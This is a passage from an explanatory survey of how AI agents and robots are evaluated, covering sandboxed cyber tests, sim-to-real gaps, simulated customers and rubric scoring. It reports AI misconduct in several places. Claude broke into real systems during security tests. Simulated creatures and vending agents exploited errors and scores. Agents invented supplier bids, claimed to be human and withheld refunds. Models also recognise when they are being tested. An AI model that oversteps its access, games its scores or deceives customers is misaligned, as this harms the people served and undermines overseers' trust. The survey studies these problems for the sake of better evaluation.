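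Someone still has to look for the evidence a log contains. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude broke into real systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic's first search missed one of the four cases. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged.

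Evaluators sometimes give models internet access on purpose. When the UK AI Security Institute did this in tests of Claude Mythos 5, the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Internet access is no longer standard in the institute's security tests.

Isolation also makes scores easier to reproduce. OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, used live websites. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to those websites had broken 13 of its 46 browser tasks, which lowered one agent's score on the browser section by 28 percentage points. They recommend freezing an environment when the benchmark is released. But an agent that has only used frozen copies gets no practice with a redesigned page, an unexpected outage or a clerk who replies to a form with a question.

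An evaluator could build a copy of the police website and record whether agents submit false tips. No real detective would read the tips, but an agent that recognized the copy might behave differently on the real site. An agent can also mistake the real internet for a simulation. Anthropic suspects that in the four break-ins, Claude may have interpreted evidence of the real internet in ways that let it keep believing it was in a simulation. The company now asks outside evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new wording still applies if the sandbox accidentally allows access.

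## Simulators as a source of reward and the gap to reality

A simulator is a program that computes how the world would respond to an action. An evaluator's copy of a police website is a simple simulator, as is a language model that plays a customer in tau2-bench. With a simulator, developers can run thousands of attempts at once and get outcomes without waiting or putting anyone at risk, but those outcomes are only predictions. The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between how a system performs in a simulator and in the world. Much of the evidence about this gap comes from robotics, where researchers can run the same task in a simulator and on a real machine.

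### Fidelity for a purpose

A robot's *policy* is the rule, now usually a neural network, that chooses its next action from what its sensors detect. A simulator has *fidelity* for a purpose if its errors don't change the answer people use it to get. Someone choosing between two policies only needs the simulator to rank them correctly, but deciding whether a robot can work near children requires knowing how often it will fail.

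Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) argue in *Sim2Real Predictivity* that people should judge a simulator mainly by whether a method that wins in it also wins in reality. A simulator that shows furniture as gray blocks may pass this test while one with a photorealistic kitchen fails because its cups never slip. But detail can still matter. When the researchers removed 5% of the triangles in their 3D scan of a room, the correlation between simulated and real results fell by 23%.

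Researchers often report how well simulated and real scores agree using the Pearson correlation, r, which is 1 when the scores lie on a rising straight line. Suppose three policies succeed 80%, 70% and 40% of the time in reality, but 50%, 40% and 10% of the time in the simulator. The correlation is 1 even though every simulated score is 30 percentage points too low.

The second measure, mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), captures errors in the simulator's ranking of policies, and its ideal value is zero. For each policy, researchers find the others that the simulator ranks incorrectly relative to it, take the largest difference in real performance, and average these differences across all policies. If the simulator swapped the first two policies in the example, the differences would be 10, 10 and 0 points, for an MMRV of 0.067. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) makes agreement with real policy outcomes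 the main goal for simulators that learn from video.

### Errors in dynamics, observation and reward

Suppose a robot has to put a cup in a sink. A simulator has a *dynamics* error if it predicts the wrong next event, such as a wet cup staying in the gripper when it would really slip. It has an *observation* error if the event is right but the sensor readings are wrong, for example because the simulated camera never shows glare from the window. It has a *reward* error if it scores the event wrongly, such as by counting a cup balanced on the edge as being in the sink. Modeling friction more accurately would help with the slipping cup but not with the glare or the scoring.

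### How small errors add up

A tiny dynamics error at each step can have a large effect after many steps. The *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, bounds this effect.

Suppose a fixed policy earns a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. A reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, where the discount γ is slightly below 1. The policy's value V(s) is its expected total discounted reward from state s. The highest possible value is 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ).

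Let r(s) be the expected reward in state s and P(s′|s) the probability that the next state is s′. Then

V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s) V(s′)

where the sum runs over all possible next states. The simulator has its own versions, r̂, P̂ and V̂, which satisfy the same equation. Subtracting the simulator's equation from the real one and regrouping gives

V(s) − V̂(s) = [r(s) − r̂(s)] + γ Σ P(s′|s) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)] + γ Σ [P(s′|s) − P̂(s′|s)] V̂(s′)

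Let D be the largest error in value, in either direction, for any state. Each part of the right-hand side has a limit:

- The reward part is at most ε_R, the largest reward error in any state.
- The middle part is at most γD, because an average of errors can't exceed the largest one.
- The last part is at most γε_P/(1 − γ). Here ε_P is the largest *total variation* error, meaning the most probability that the simulator moves from the right next states to wrong ones. Moving that much probability can change the expected value by at most ε_P times the whole scale, which is 1/(1 − γ).

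So D ≤ ε_R + γD + γε_P/(1 − γ). Moving γD to the left and dividing by 1 − γ gives the lemma:

D ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_P/(1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99, ε_R = 0 and ε_P = 0.001, the limit on the error in value is 0.99 × 0.001/0.0001 = 9.9. The highest possible value is 100, so an error of 0.001 at each step allows an error in value of almost 10% of that maximum.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this limit is somewhat pessimistic, because it keeps counting new errors for probability that the simulator has already misplaced. Their exact limit for the same numbers is 9.0. The error reaches that limit if the real robot works forever, earning 1 at every step, but the simulator gives it a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking down permanently at each step. The difference matters more for larger errors. With ε_P = 0.02, the usual formula gives 198,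 which is meaningless on a scale of 100, while the exact limit is 66. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) suggests that, since no tighter analysis is possible, improvements have to come from how developers train their simulators.

The lemma assumes that the policy acts the same way in the same state. A robot that relies on a camera may act differently if the simulated images don't look like real ones. The lemma also treats every wrong next state as completely wrong. A simulator that always places the cup one millimeter too far left has an ε_P of 1, the largest possible value, even if the millimeter makes no difference to the task. For a physical robot, comparing simulated and real results is therefore usually more informative than calculating the limit.

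### Why optimization finds the errors

Developers usually choose or train a policy to get a high simulated score, but the score can be high either because the policy is good or because the simulator is wrong in its favor. Suppose 99 policies are each worth 50, and the simulator scores them correctly. Another is worth 42 but often enters a state that the simulator overvalues, so it scores 51 and is chosen. Lobel and Parr show that the loss from optimizing in a simulator can be up to twice the limit on the error in a single policy's score, because the simulator may undervalue the best policy as well as overvalue the chosen one.

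Training can make this problem worse than it is when choosing from a fixed list, because training reinforces whatever raised the simulated reward and can take the policy into states where nobody has compared the simulator with reality.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a simulator exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the simulator but lower in reality. The paper proves that, for tasks with finitely many states and actions, such a pair exists unless the simulator and reality rank all policies identically or all policies score the same in one of the two. This also holds among nearly optimal policies, so discarding the bad ones doesn't solve the problem.

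The theorem doesn't imply that the reversals are large, and the paper shows how to limit them by planning less far ahead. With ε_P = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, or a horizon of about 100 steps, one policy could be almost 9 points better than another in reality and almost 9 points worse in the simulator. To rule out reversals with both gaps above 1 point, developers would have to plan no more than about 32 steps ahead, so the policy would give little weight to anything later.

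*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects researchers' examples of errors exploited in simulated evolution. This method repeatedly keeps the highest-scoring designs and varies them at random. Karl Sims used it to produce swimming creatures in a simulator that approximated motion well at ordinary speeds but accumulated errors in fast movements. Some creatures twitched small body parts so quickly that these errors supplied free energy and pushed them through the water at unrealistic speeds. After Sims fixed this and other bugs, evolution produced creatures that moved without violating the laws of physics.

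In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for braking aircraft as they land on a carrier. Nearly perfect solutions appeared suspiciously early. They applied a force so large that its value no longer fit in the computer's memory and rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore recorded almost no stress on the aircraft or pilot and gave the solutions a perfect score.

### A robot that slid along walls

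Kadian and colleagues measured how much a simulator error can distort a comparison of navigation policies when the policies exploit it. They studied Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces that a 2019 robot navigation competition had used. They scanned a laboratory room with cardboard obstacles, loaded the scan into Habitat, and tested nine policies on the same trips in the real room and the simulated one. The 405 real trips took 40.5 hours.

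With settings close to those of the competition, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.18. Almost every policy succeeded nearly every time in the simulator, while real success rates varied widely. For a second score, which also rewards short paths, the correlation was 0.60, but the simulator put 9 of the 36 pairs of policies in the wrong order.

One cause was the way Habitat handled collisions. The real robot stops when it touches a wall, but the simulated one slid along it, which let policies take shortcuts. Many simulators and video game engines allow sliding because it makes movement smooth for a human player. Habitat also made paths look even shorter by measuring the distance traveled in each step as a straight line, even if that line passed through a wall.

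The team then tried every combination of sliding on or off with 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. With sliding off and no random error, the correlation rose to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the path score, and only five pairs were in the wrong order. The simulated test took less than a minute. These correlations may be optimistic, because the team chose the settings using the same nine policies and the same room. Removing random error helped, which is surprising because real robots never move exactly as instructed. The team suspects that its model of this error didn't match real conditions.

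### Fitting, randomizing and adding noise

Developers can fit a simulator to measurements of the real machine. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey describe an early example in *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), using the Khepera, a wheeled robot less than 6 centimeters across. They wrote equations for its wheels and sensors from elementary physics, but left some constants open. Then they recorded the robot's sensor readings and wheel speeds under known conditions, and chose the constants that made the simulation match these recordings most closely. Each new machine needs careful measurement, and the Khepera was unusually easy to model. Jakobi and his colleagues warned that the method soon becomes less feasible as a robot's interactions with its surroundings become more complex.

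Newer tools reduce the work of building a simulated scene. In *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a user films a room for a few minutes, and software reconstructs it in three dimensions for a physics simulator. A separate model builds the movable objects from photographs. Creating a scene typically takes less than 20 minutes of human effort. The average correlation between simulated and real performance was 0.9 in the 2025 paper and 0.83 in a later version, which used 600 real trials.

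The reconstruction mainly reduces observation errors. The simulator uses default settings for physical contact and estimates an object's mass from a default density unless the user enters a value. A full bottle and an empty one could therefore look right in the simulator but wrongly weigh the same. To bring simulated results closer to real ones, the team also gives each policy extra training on simulated images, so the policy in the simulator differs slightly from the one on the real robot.

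If nobody knows the right value for a simulator setting, such as the friction of a tabletop, developers can use *domain randomization*, in which the simulator draws the value from a range at the start of each training attempt. Developers can also randomize masses, lighting and camera positions. A policy that works at only one level of friction gets a low average score, so training favors policies that work across the range. Kadian and colleagues mention four-legged robots that learned to walk this way and worked well in the real world.

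Training on more varied conditions usually takes longer, and somebody has to choose the ranges. Too narrow a range may exclude the real value, while too wide a range can produce an overcautious policy, much as allowing for many absorption rates led to smaller drug doses. Randomization also can't remove an error that every version of the simulator shares. For example, varying floor friction in Habitat wouldn't have made the simulated robot stop at walls.

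Developers can also add noise, meaning small random changes to sensor readings and movements at every step. Jakobi and colleagues evolved controllers for the Khepera with no noise, with the amount they had measured on the real robot, and with twice that amount. They ran five evolutions at each noise level for each of two tasks, and scored by eye how closely the real robot's behavior matched the simulation. The average scores out of 10 for avoiding obstacles were 6.2 with no noise, 8.0 with the measured amount and 6.8 with twice that amount. The average scores for moving toward a light were 5.6, 7.8 and 5.4, in the same order.

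The samples are small and the scores subjective, but individual failures show why the amount of noise matters. One controller that had evolved without noise circled the simulated room by turning exactly 90 degrees. The real robot's turns were never exact, so it hit obstacles on the side where its controller ignored the sensors. A light-seeking controller from the noisiest simulator moved forward only when random noise pushed the readings of both its sensors high enough. The real sensors were less noisy, so the robot jittered from side to side and made little progress. Developers need measurements to set the noise correctly, and they need more trials to compare two policies because noise makes each score less reliable.

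### Correcting simulated scores with real trials

Developers can also leave the simulator as it is and correct its scores. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run many simulated trials and repeat a random sample of them on a real robot. Their estimate of real performance is

average simulated score in all trials + average of (real score − simulated score) in the repeated trials

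For example, if the simulated average is 0.70 and real scores in the repeated trials average 0.15 lower than simulated ones, the estimate is 0.55. A statistical method then gives a range that contains the true average with a chosen probability. The range is narrow when the difference between real and simulated scores varies little from trial to trial, even if that difference is large.

In one experiment, a robot trained to put a tomato on a plate had to do the same with other objects. The team tested 60 objects both in reality and in simulation, and up to 700 more in simulation only. Real and simulated scores for the same object had a correlation of 0.72, and adding the simulation results narrowed the 90% range of the estimate from 0.187 to 0.160. The method needed over 25% fewer real trials than real testing alone would have needed for the same precision.

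For a second policy, the correlation depended heavily on one of the object's four starting positions. With all four, the correlation was 0.59, and the method saved over 20% of the real trials. Removing the fourth lowered the correlation to about −0.05 and eliminated the savings. The fourth position was harder than the others both in the simulator and in reality, which probably accounted for most of the agreement. Among the three easier positions, the simulated scores did not help predict where the robot would do better or worse.

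The main drawback is that every policy still needs real trials. A simulator's errors depend on what the policy does, so a correction measured before further training may be wrong afterwards.

### Video models as simulators

It is hard to write accurate physical equations for liquids, cloth or a soft lunch bag. A *world model* instead learns from recordings to predict what happens next. Many current ones generate video. The model takes the current camera images and the robot's next movements, and generates the images that should follow. The policy uses these images to choose further movements, and the process repeats.

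Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes a large test of this approach. The team further trained its video generator, Veo 2, on robot data and used it to evaluate eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot. The evaluation covered five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. People watched the generated eight-second videos and judged whether the robot had succeeded. The simulator ranked the policies accurately but underestimated their success rates, when checked against real trials, which numbered more than 1,600 across the whole study.

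The team also changed the scenes with an image editor, adding a colored cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle, and then recreated the changes with real objects. For the strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would matter least and the unfamiliar objects most. The correlation was 0.86, though four kinds of change are too few to establish it firmly. The policies were difficult to compare on the unfamiliar objects because every policy did badly.

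Generated video is particularly useful for tests that would be dangerous in reality. In one scene, someone told the robot, "Quick, grab the red block!", and its gripper touched a human hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors still inside. The team saw the same behavior when it recreated both scenes with props. A simulator can reveal such dangers before anyone gets hurt, but a video without an accident is weak evidence of safety because Veo makes physical errors. It sometimes made an object appear from nowhere while the gripper was touching something else, and it had trouble with contact between objects, especially small ones.

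Later papers have reported even closer agreement. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.983 between simulated and real success rates for six policies, based on 90 sessions per policy. But the video model was given the sequence of actions for each session, so the policies didn't have to react to generated images. This tests the model's dynamics well, but it doesn't show whether its images would lead a policy to make the same choices. The result also depends on GPT-5, which judged whether each video showed success. *PlayWorld* (2026) compared 20 real trials with 50 simulated ones for each policy and found a correlation of 0.88.

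Agreement can vary greatly between tasks. *Physical Canvas* (2026) reports that adding information about the physical state to a model's training raised the average correlation across four tasks from 0.602 to 0.885. The correlation rose most for handling test tubes and blocks, and barely changed for a Rubik's Cube, where it was already very high.

Video models also err in both directions. Veo's success rates were too low, while both models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks too easy, though that comparison had only five real trials per task and policy. *DreamTrue* (2026) identifies one cause of such overestimates. The models it used for comparison often showed failed grasps as successful, particularly when the policy seldom succeeded. Its own model reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. Both errors were measured against a physics simulator,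 so they don't show how well either model matches real robots.

A good correlation also holds only for policies like those tested. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the generated video. Training inside the simulator tends to produce such policies.

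In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026), a humanoid robot had to grasp and lift a box. During training, the policy moved the robot's hand into a lifting pose without taking hold of the box, and the world model predicted that the box would jump into the robot's hand. The researchers ran this policy on the real robot, recorded what happened, and used the recordings to correct the model.

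*HaWMPO* (2026) tries to prevent such exploits by reducing the reward for parts of an attempt where the generated video appears badly wrong. This uses no extra robot time during training, but it can't penalize errors it fails to detect. Running the policy on a real robot can reveal errors that nobody anticipated, though researchers may have to repeat this whenever further training leads the policy to a new one.

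## Simulated people and workplaces

Many agents work with people, so testing them in a simulator requires simulated people. Developers usually have a language model play each person, giving it an identity and a goal. In τ-bench, the customer-service test in which a silent agent could pass some tasks, simulating one retail customer cost about $0.23 in 2024.

### How a language model plays a customer

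*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) gives the model that plays the customer an instruction that the agent never sees. In one task, the customer is Mei Davis, who is in debt, sad and "very brief". She wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers the one that saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts.

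At each turn, the model receives this instruction and the conversation so far, and writes the customer's next message. It doesn't receive what the agent looks up in the database. When it writes a stop signal, the conversation ends and a program checks the result. For Davis, the agent must have returned the bottle and changed nothing else, and its messages must contain the numbers 54.04 and 41.64.

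This check works only if the instruction leads to a single correct outcome. If it didn't specify a payment method, for example, the customer might choose a different one each time, and a good agent could fail. The team therefore tried out each instruction and rewrote it until they found no ambiguity. But removing ambiguity also excludes customers who haven't decided what they want.

The customer's wording varies at random, so evaluators can repeat a task to measure the agent's consistency. Yao and colleagues define pass^k as the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task. For a task with c successes in n attempts, they estimate it as C(c, k)/C(n, k), the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes, and then average over tasks. GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at retail tasks, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. If every task had been equally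 hard, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so the agent must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others.

Later versions expand the customer's role. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes a telecom section of tau2-bench in which the customer can also use tools, as in technical support, where the caller has to try things on their own device. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) adds emotions.

### Simulated customers compared with people

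Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most general-purpose models playing the customer, up to 77.8%.

The simulated customers were easier to serve than people. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, and only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulated customers also tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers all at once, so the agent had less to ask for. People were more likely to complain when something went wrong.

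Making simulators more realistic is difficult. Models trained to imitate users were less realistic overall than most of the general-purpose models. On 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini about the differences they had found and asked it to act accordingly. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

An average can also hide differences between people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) grouped participants by age and by dialect or country, recruiting about 40 people for most groups. Each person attempted 4 of 18 retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. The researchers had chosen three tasks at each of six success rates for the agent with simulated customers (0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%), so its average with simulated customers was 50%.

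The calibration error in the table is the average absolute difference between simulated and human success rates across the six levels, so overestimates on some tasks can't cancel out underestimates on others.

| Group | Success with people | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
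| US, Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The simulated average of 50% was almost exactly right for speakers of Standard American English and about 11 points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference between the dialects remained statistically significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, although one of the dialect groups in that age range had only 22 members. The differences between countries were not significant.

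Some of the calibration error may come from how the researchers chose the tasks. They ran each task five times, and a task with a true success rate of 20% fails all five attempts about a third of the time. This may partly explain why American participants succeeded on 30.8% of the tasks in the 0% group. It doesn't explain why they succeeded on only 39% of the tasks in the 60% group, though three tasks per level is a small sample. It also doesn't explain the difference between dialects, because every group of participants had the same tasks.

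The choice of simulator also affects the score. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same agent scored 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A company comparing its agent with a competitor's could therefore mistake a difference between simulated customers for a better agent.

The people in both studies were also acting, from written instructions. A participant could cause a failure by forgetting to mention the pet bed, a mistake that a customer who really owned one might not make. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators, and blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulators. Success rates with real customers could therefore be higher than in these studies.

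Participants also often disagreed with the automatic check. Zhou and colleagues found that participants rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check as successful, and 33% of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. The 33% may include conversations in which the agent correctly refused a request. Making the simulated customer more realistic would not fix this problem, because the check does not take the customer's opinion into account.

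### Patients made from case reports

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) turns 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises in which a physician or an AI system asks questions, orders tests and then commits to one diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper answers questions about the patient using the full case file, which includes the correct diagnosis. It provides only the information requested and refuses requests that are too vague.

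A case file has no results for tests that nobody ordered. If the Gatekeeper answered "not available", the doctor could infer that the original team had considered the test unnecessary, a clue the doctor wouldn't get from a real patient. The Gatekeeper model therefore makes up some findings. Physicians reviewed 508 real and synthetic replies, but they could judge only whether an invented result was plausible, not whether it was true of that patient. Real tests sometimes give misleading results, but a model that knows the diagnosis may invent results that fit it too neatly.

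Microsoft's MAI-DxO coordinates several language models that act as a panel of clinicians. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reports that it correctly diagnosed up to 85% of the cases. The physicians got 20% right, according to *Microsoft AI outperforms doctors in diagnostic accuracy, cost efficiency* (OR Manager, 2025), but they worked without colleagues or reference materials (PYMNTS, *Microsoft Pushes Toward ‘Medical Superintelligence’ in Healthcare*). Success with such unusual cases may not show any skill with common ones (The Stack, *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*).

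The benchmark also leaves out much of a doctor's work. The Gatekeeper answers in clinical language, so somebody has already examined the patient and turned "my chest feels funny on the stairs" into a finding. Nobody has to gain the trust of a patient who is embarrassed about drinking, or decide what to do when a patient refuses a test. The exercise ends with the diagnosis, before any treatment. Every journal case involves an illness worth publishing, so those cases can't show how often a system would order needless tests for a healthy person. The results are good evidence that MAI-DxO can choose and interpret tests in difficult published cases, but much weaker evidence about how it would do with patients in a clinic.

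### A simulated shop and a real one

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) simulates a business in which an agent runs a vending machine. The agent starts with $500, pays a daily fee of $2, orders stock by email and sets prices. GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies, based on web searches about real wholesalers. A second AI agent stands in for the person who would restock the machine.

The customers never speak. For each product, GPT-4o sets a normal price, a normal level of sales and a price elasticity, which determines how much sales fall when the price rises. With an elasticity of −2, for example, a price 10% above normal reduces sales by about 20%. The program then adjusts sales for the day, month, weather and range of products, and adds random variation.

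Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But in its shortest run, it treated an order as delivered before it arrived, failed to restock the machine and decided to close the business. When the $2 fee continued, it tried to contact the FBI.

In *Project Vend*, Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a real shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. The shop lost money. Claude gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, sold metal cubes at a loss and gave one away. It also told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.

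The simulation had predicted one kind of failure, in which an agent loses track of the facts and becomes increasingly alarmed. In the real shop, Claude invented a conversation with a nonexistent employee, claimed to be a person in a blue blazer, and sent many emails to Anthropic's security staff when questioned. Memory has remained a problem in real shops. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI manager of a San Francisco store forgot a policy it had written.

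The simulation couldn't have predicted the discounts, because its customers could only buy or not buy. The real customers were unusual too, since many worked at Anthropic and were trying to make Claude misbehave. Andon Labs later installed seven machines at AI and related companies, with more than 500 users. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that none made a meaningful profit and that the agents regularly put pleasing customers ahead of making money, with one agreeing to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1.

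A follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), describes a second phase with newer models and better tools. Claude could now see what each item had cost and had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. But Claude was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions in advance, which a 1958 US law forbids, and offered someone a security job at less than the minimum wage. It also accepted an unsupported claim about a vote and announced that an employee had become chief executive.

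Designers can include such situations in a simulator only after somebody has thought of them. Vending-Bench 2 has suppliers who try to exploit the agent, and Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* says the benchmark builds on lessons from real deployments.

Agents in the newer simulations have also failed in the opposite way, by being too ruthless. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 reached a record average balance of $11,182 but invented competing bids from suppliers, broke agreements with other agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. The score is the money left at the end, so an unpaid refund raises it. *AutoVend* (2026) notes that it is hard to tell from final outcomes alone why agents succeed or fail, and that other tests therefore also trace gains and losses to particular actions.

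The real shops used older models, so this contrast doesn't show that simulation makes agents ruthless, but simulation may still contribute. In the conference talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) describes a run in which Claude Fable considered withholding a refund for a defective item because the customer was simulated and couldn't be harmed.

### When a model recognizes the test

Even a perfect simulation of customers might not show how a language model would treat real customers, because the model can reason about whether anyone will get hurt. A robot's policy may react differently to simulated images than to real ones, but it doesn't reason about harm.

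*EvalDetectBench* (2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish records of tests from records of real use. It reports AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real case. Guessing would give 0.5. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and in every family of closed models the newer release did better than the older one.

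These figures measure what models can recognize when asked, but not how often a model thinks about this while working or whether it then acts differently. If it does act differently, it might behave better because it expects evaluators to read the record, or worse because it believes the customer isn't real.

Tests with real customers avoid this problem, but researchers can't easily repeat them. At a radio station run by Gemini, a listener asked for a song strongly associated with Nazi marches, and Gemini played it. One incident shows that this can happen, but not how often. Andon Labs therefore copied the station, including its real history, and simulated what happened from that point 25 times for each model. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of the trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never played it. With only 25 trials, a model that never played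 the song could still have a true rate of up to about 11%, at 95% confidence.

Petersson reports that agents showed far fewer signs of recognizing the simulation when they started from a real history, especially in the first few turns. But every new message after the copy is made comes from the simulator, so the method probably works better for testing a single decision than for testing another year of business.

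## Rubrics as scores and rewards

Much professional work ends in a written answer, such as advice about someone's symptoms. Developers often grade these answers with a rubric because they can't check them by inspecting a database or running a simulator. Each *criterion* in a rubric describes a feature an answer might have, such as a statement that antibiotics don't treat viral infections. Its *weight* is the number of points an answer gains for having that feature, or loses if the feature is a fault.

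A general rubric applies the same criteria, such as "is concise" and "contains correct information", to every task, while a task-specific rubric has separate criteria for each question. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes rubrics that grade a few qualities on a scale from *atomic* rubrics, in which the judge answers only yes or no to each criterion.

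A judge can give a separate verdict on each criterion and let a program add up the points, which shows where the answer lost points. Alternatively, the judge can consider all the criteria together and give one overall score. This hides the reasons for the score, but it lets the judge decide how much each criterion matters for that answer.

### From verdicts to a score

For separate verdicts, let wₖ be the weight of criterion k, and let vₖ(y) be 1 if answer y meets it and 0 if not. The usual score is

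S(y) = Σ wₖ vₖ(y) / (sum of the positive weights)

Suppose someone asks what to do after missing a dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and the rubric has four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to get urgent help for unusual bleeding | +10 | Yes |
| Asks when the missed dose was due | +5 | No |
| Suggests a way to keep track of doses | +3 | No |
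| Recommends taking a double dose | −8 | Yes |

The positive weights total 18, so the answer scores (10 − 8)/18 = 0.11. Without the dangerous advice it would score 10/18 = 0.56, and with only the dangerous advice it would score −0.44.

An empty reply scores 0, so this rubric ranks a dangerous answer with a good warning above no answer. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, calls such scoring "compensatory", because points for one criterion can make up for failure on another. The benchmark has 30 criteria for each case and gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10. This prevents an answer from earning credit for a few easy points, but good advice can still offset a dangerous error. Developers who consider the double dose unacceptable could make that criterion a veto.

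### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, in May 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create it, and it covers 26 specialties and 49 languages. It has 5,000 conversations, most generated by models, and 48,562 criteria written by the doctors. A typical conversation has 11 criteria, each worth between −10 and 10 points.

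GPT-4.1 decides which criteria an answer meets. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) compared its verdicts with physicians' on 3,000 randomly chosen examples, using macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each verdict ("met" and "not met") and averages the two results. The model scored 0.707 against physicians, while physicians scored 0.681 against one another. By this measure, GPT-4.1 agrees with a doctor about as well as another doctor does. But a panel of doctors can average out some of its members' disagreements, while a mistake that a single model makes every time stays in the score.

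Agnoli and colleagues also used the criteria to grade AI Overviews, the summaries Google generates above its search results. The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points, scoring much higher on accuracy (54.2%) than on completeness (21.6%), perhaps partly because search summaries are short. Where a rubric anticipated a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim, 22.2% of the overviews contained it. A single overall grade would not have separated omissions from dangerous mistakes. The people who checked the study's data had no clinical expertise, so the research depended on judgments that doctors had already written down.

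A later test, HealthBench Professional, uses questions from clinicians. *MDIA* (2026) reports that the test's developers selected 525 cases from 15,079 conversations. Scores are adjusted for length because a longer answer has more chances to meet positive criteria. The best published score in spring 2026 was 0.590, for ChatGPT for Clinicians. LLM Reference, a website that tracks benchmarks, lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 60.5 out of 100 in July, and the best models at the end of 2026 probably score higher. The score counts points rather than whole answers, so a score of 60 doesn't mean that 60% of the answers are correct.

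Scores from different companies may not be comparable. LLM Reference warns against comparing OpenAI's figure with Anthropic's HealthBench results, because the scoring differs. *MDIA* also points out that a reference program for running the test gives the model only the user's last message, although 115 of the 525 cases have a second message that refines the question. A model tested this way may lose points for not using information from the earlier message, which it never received.

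### PaperBench's tree of requirements

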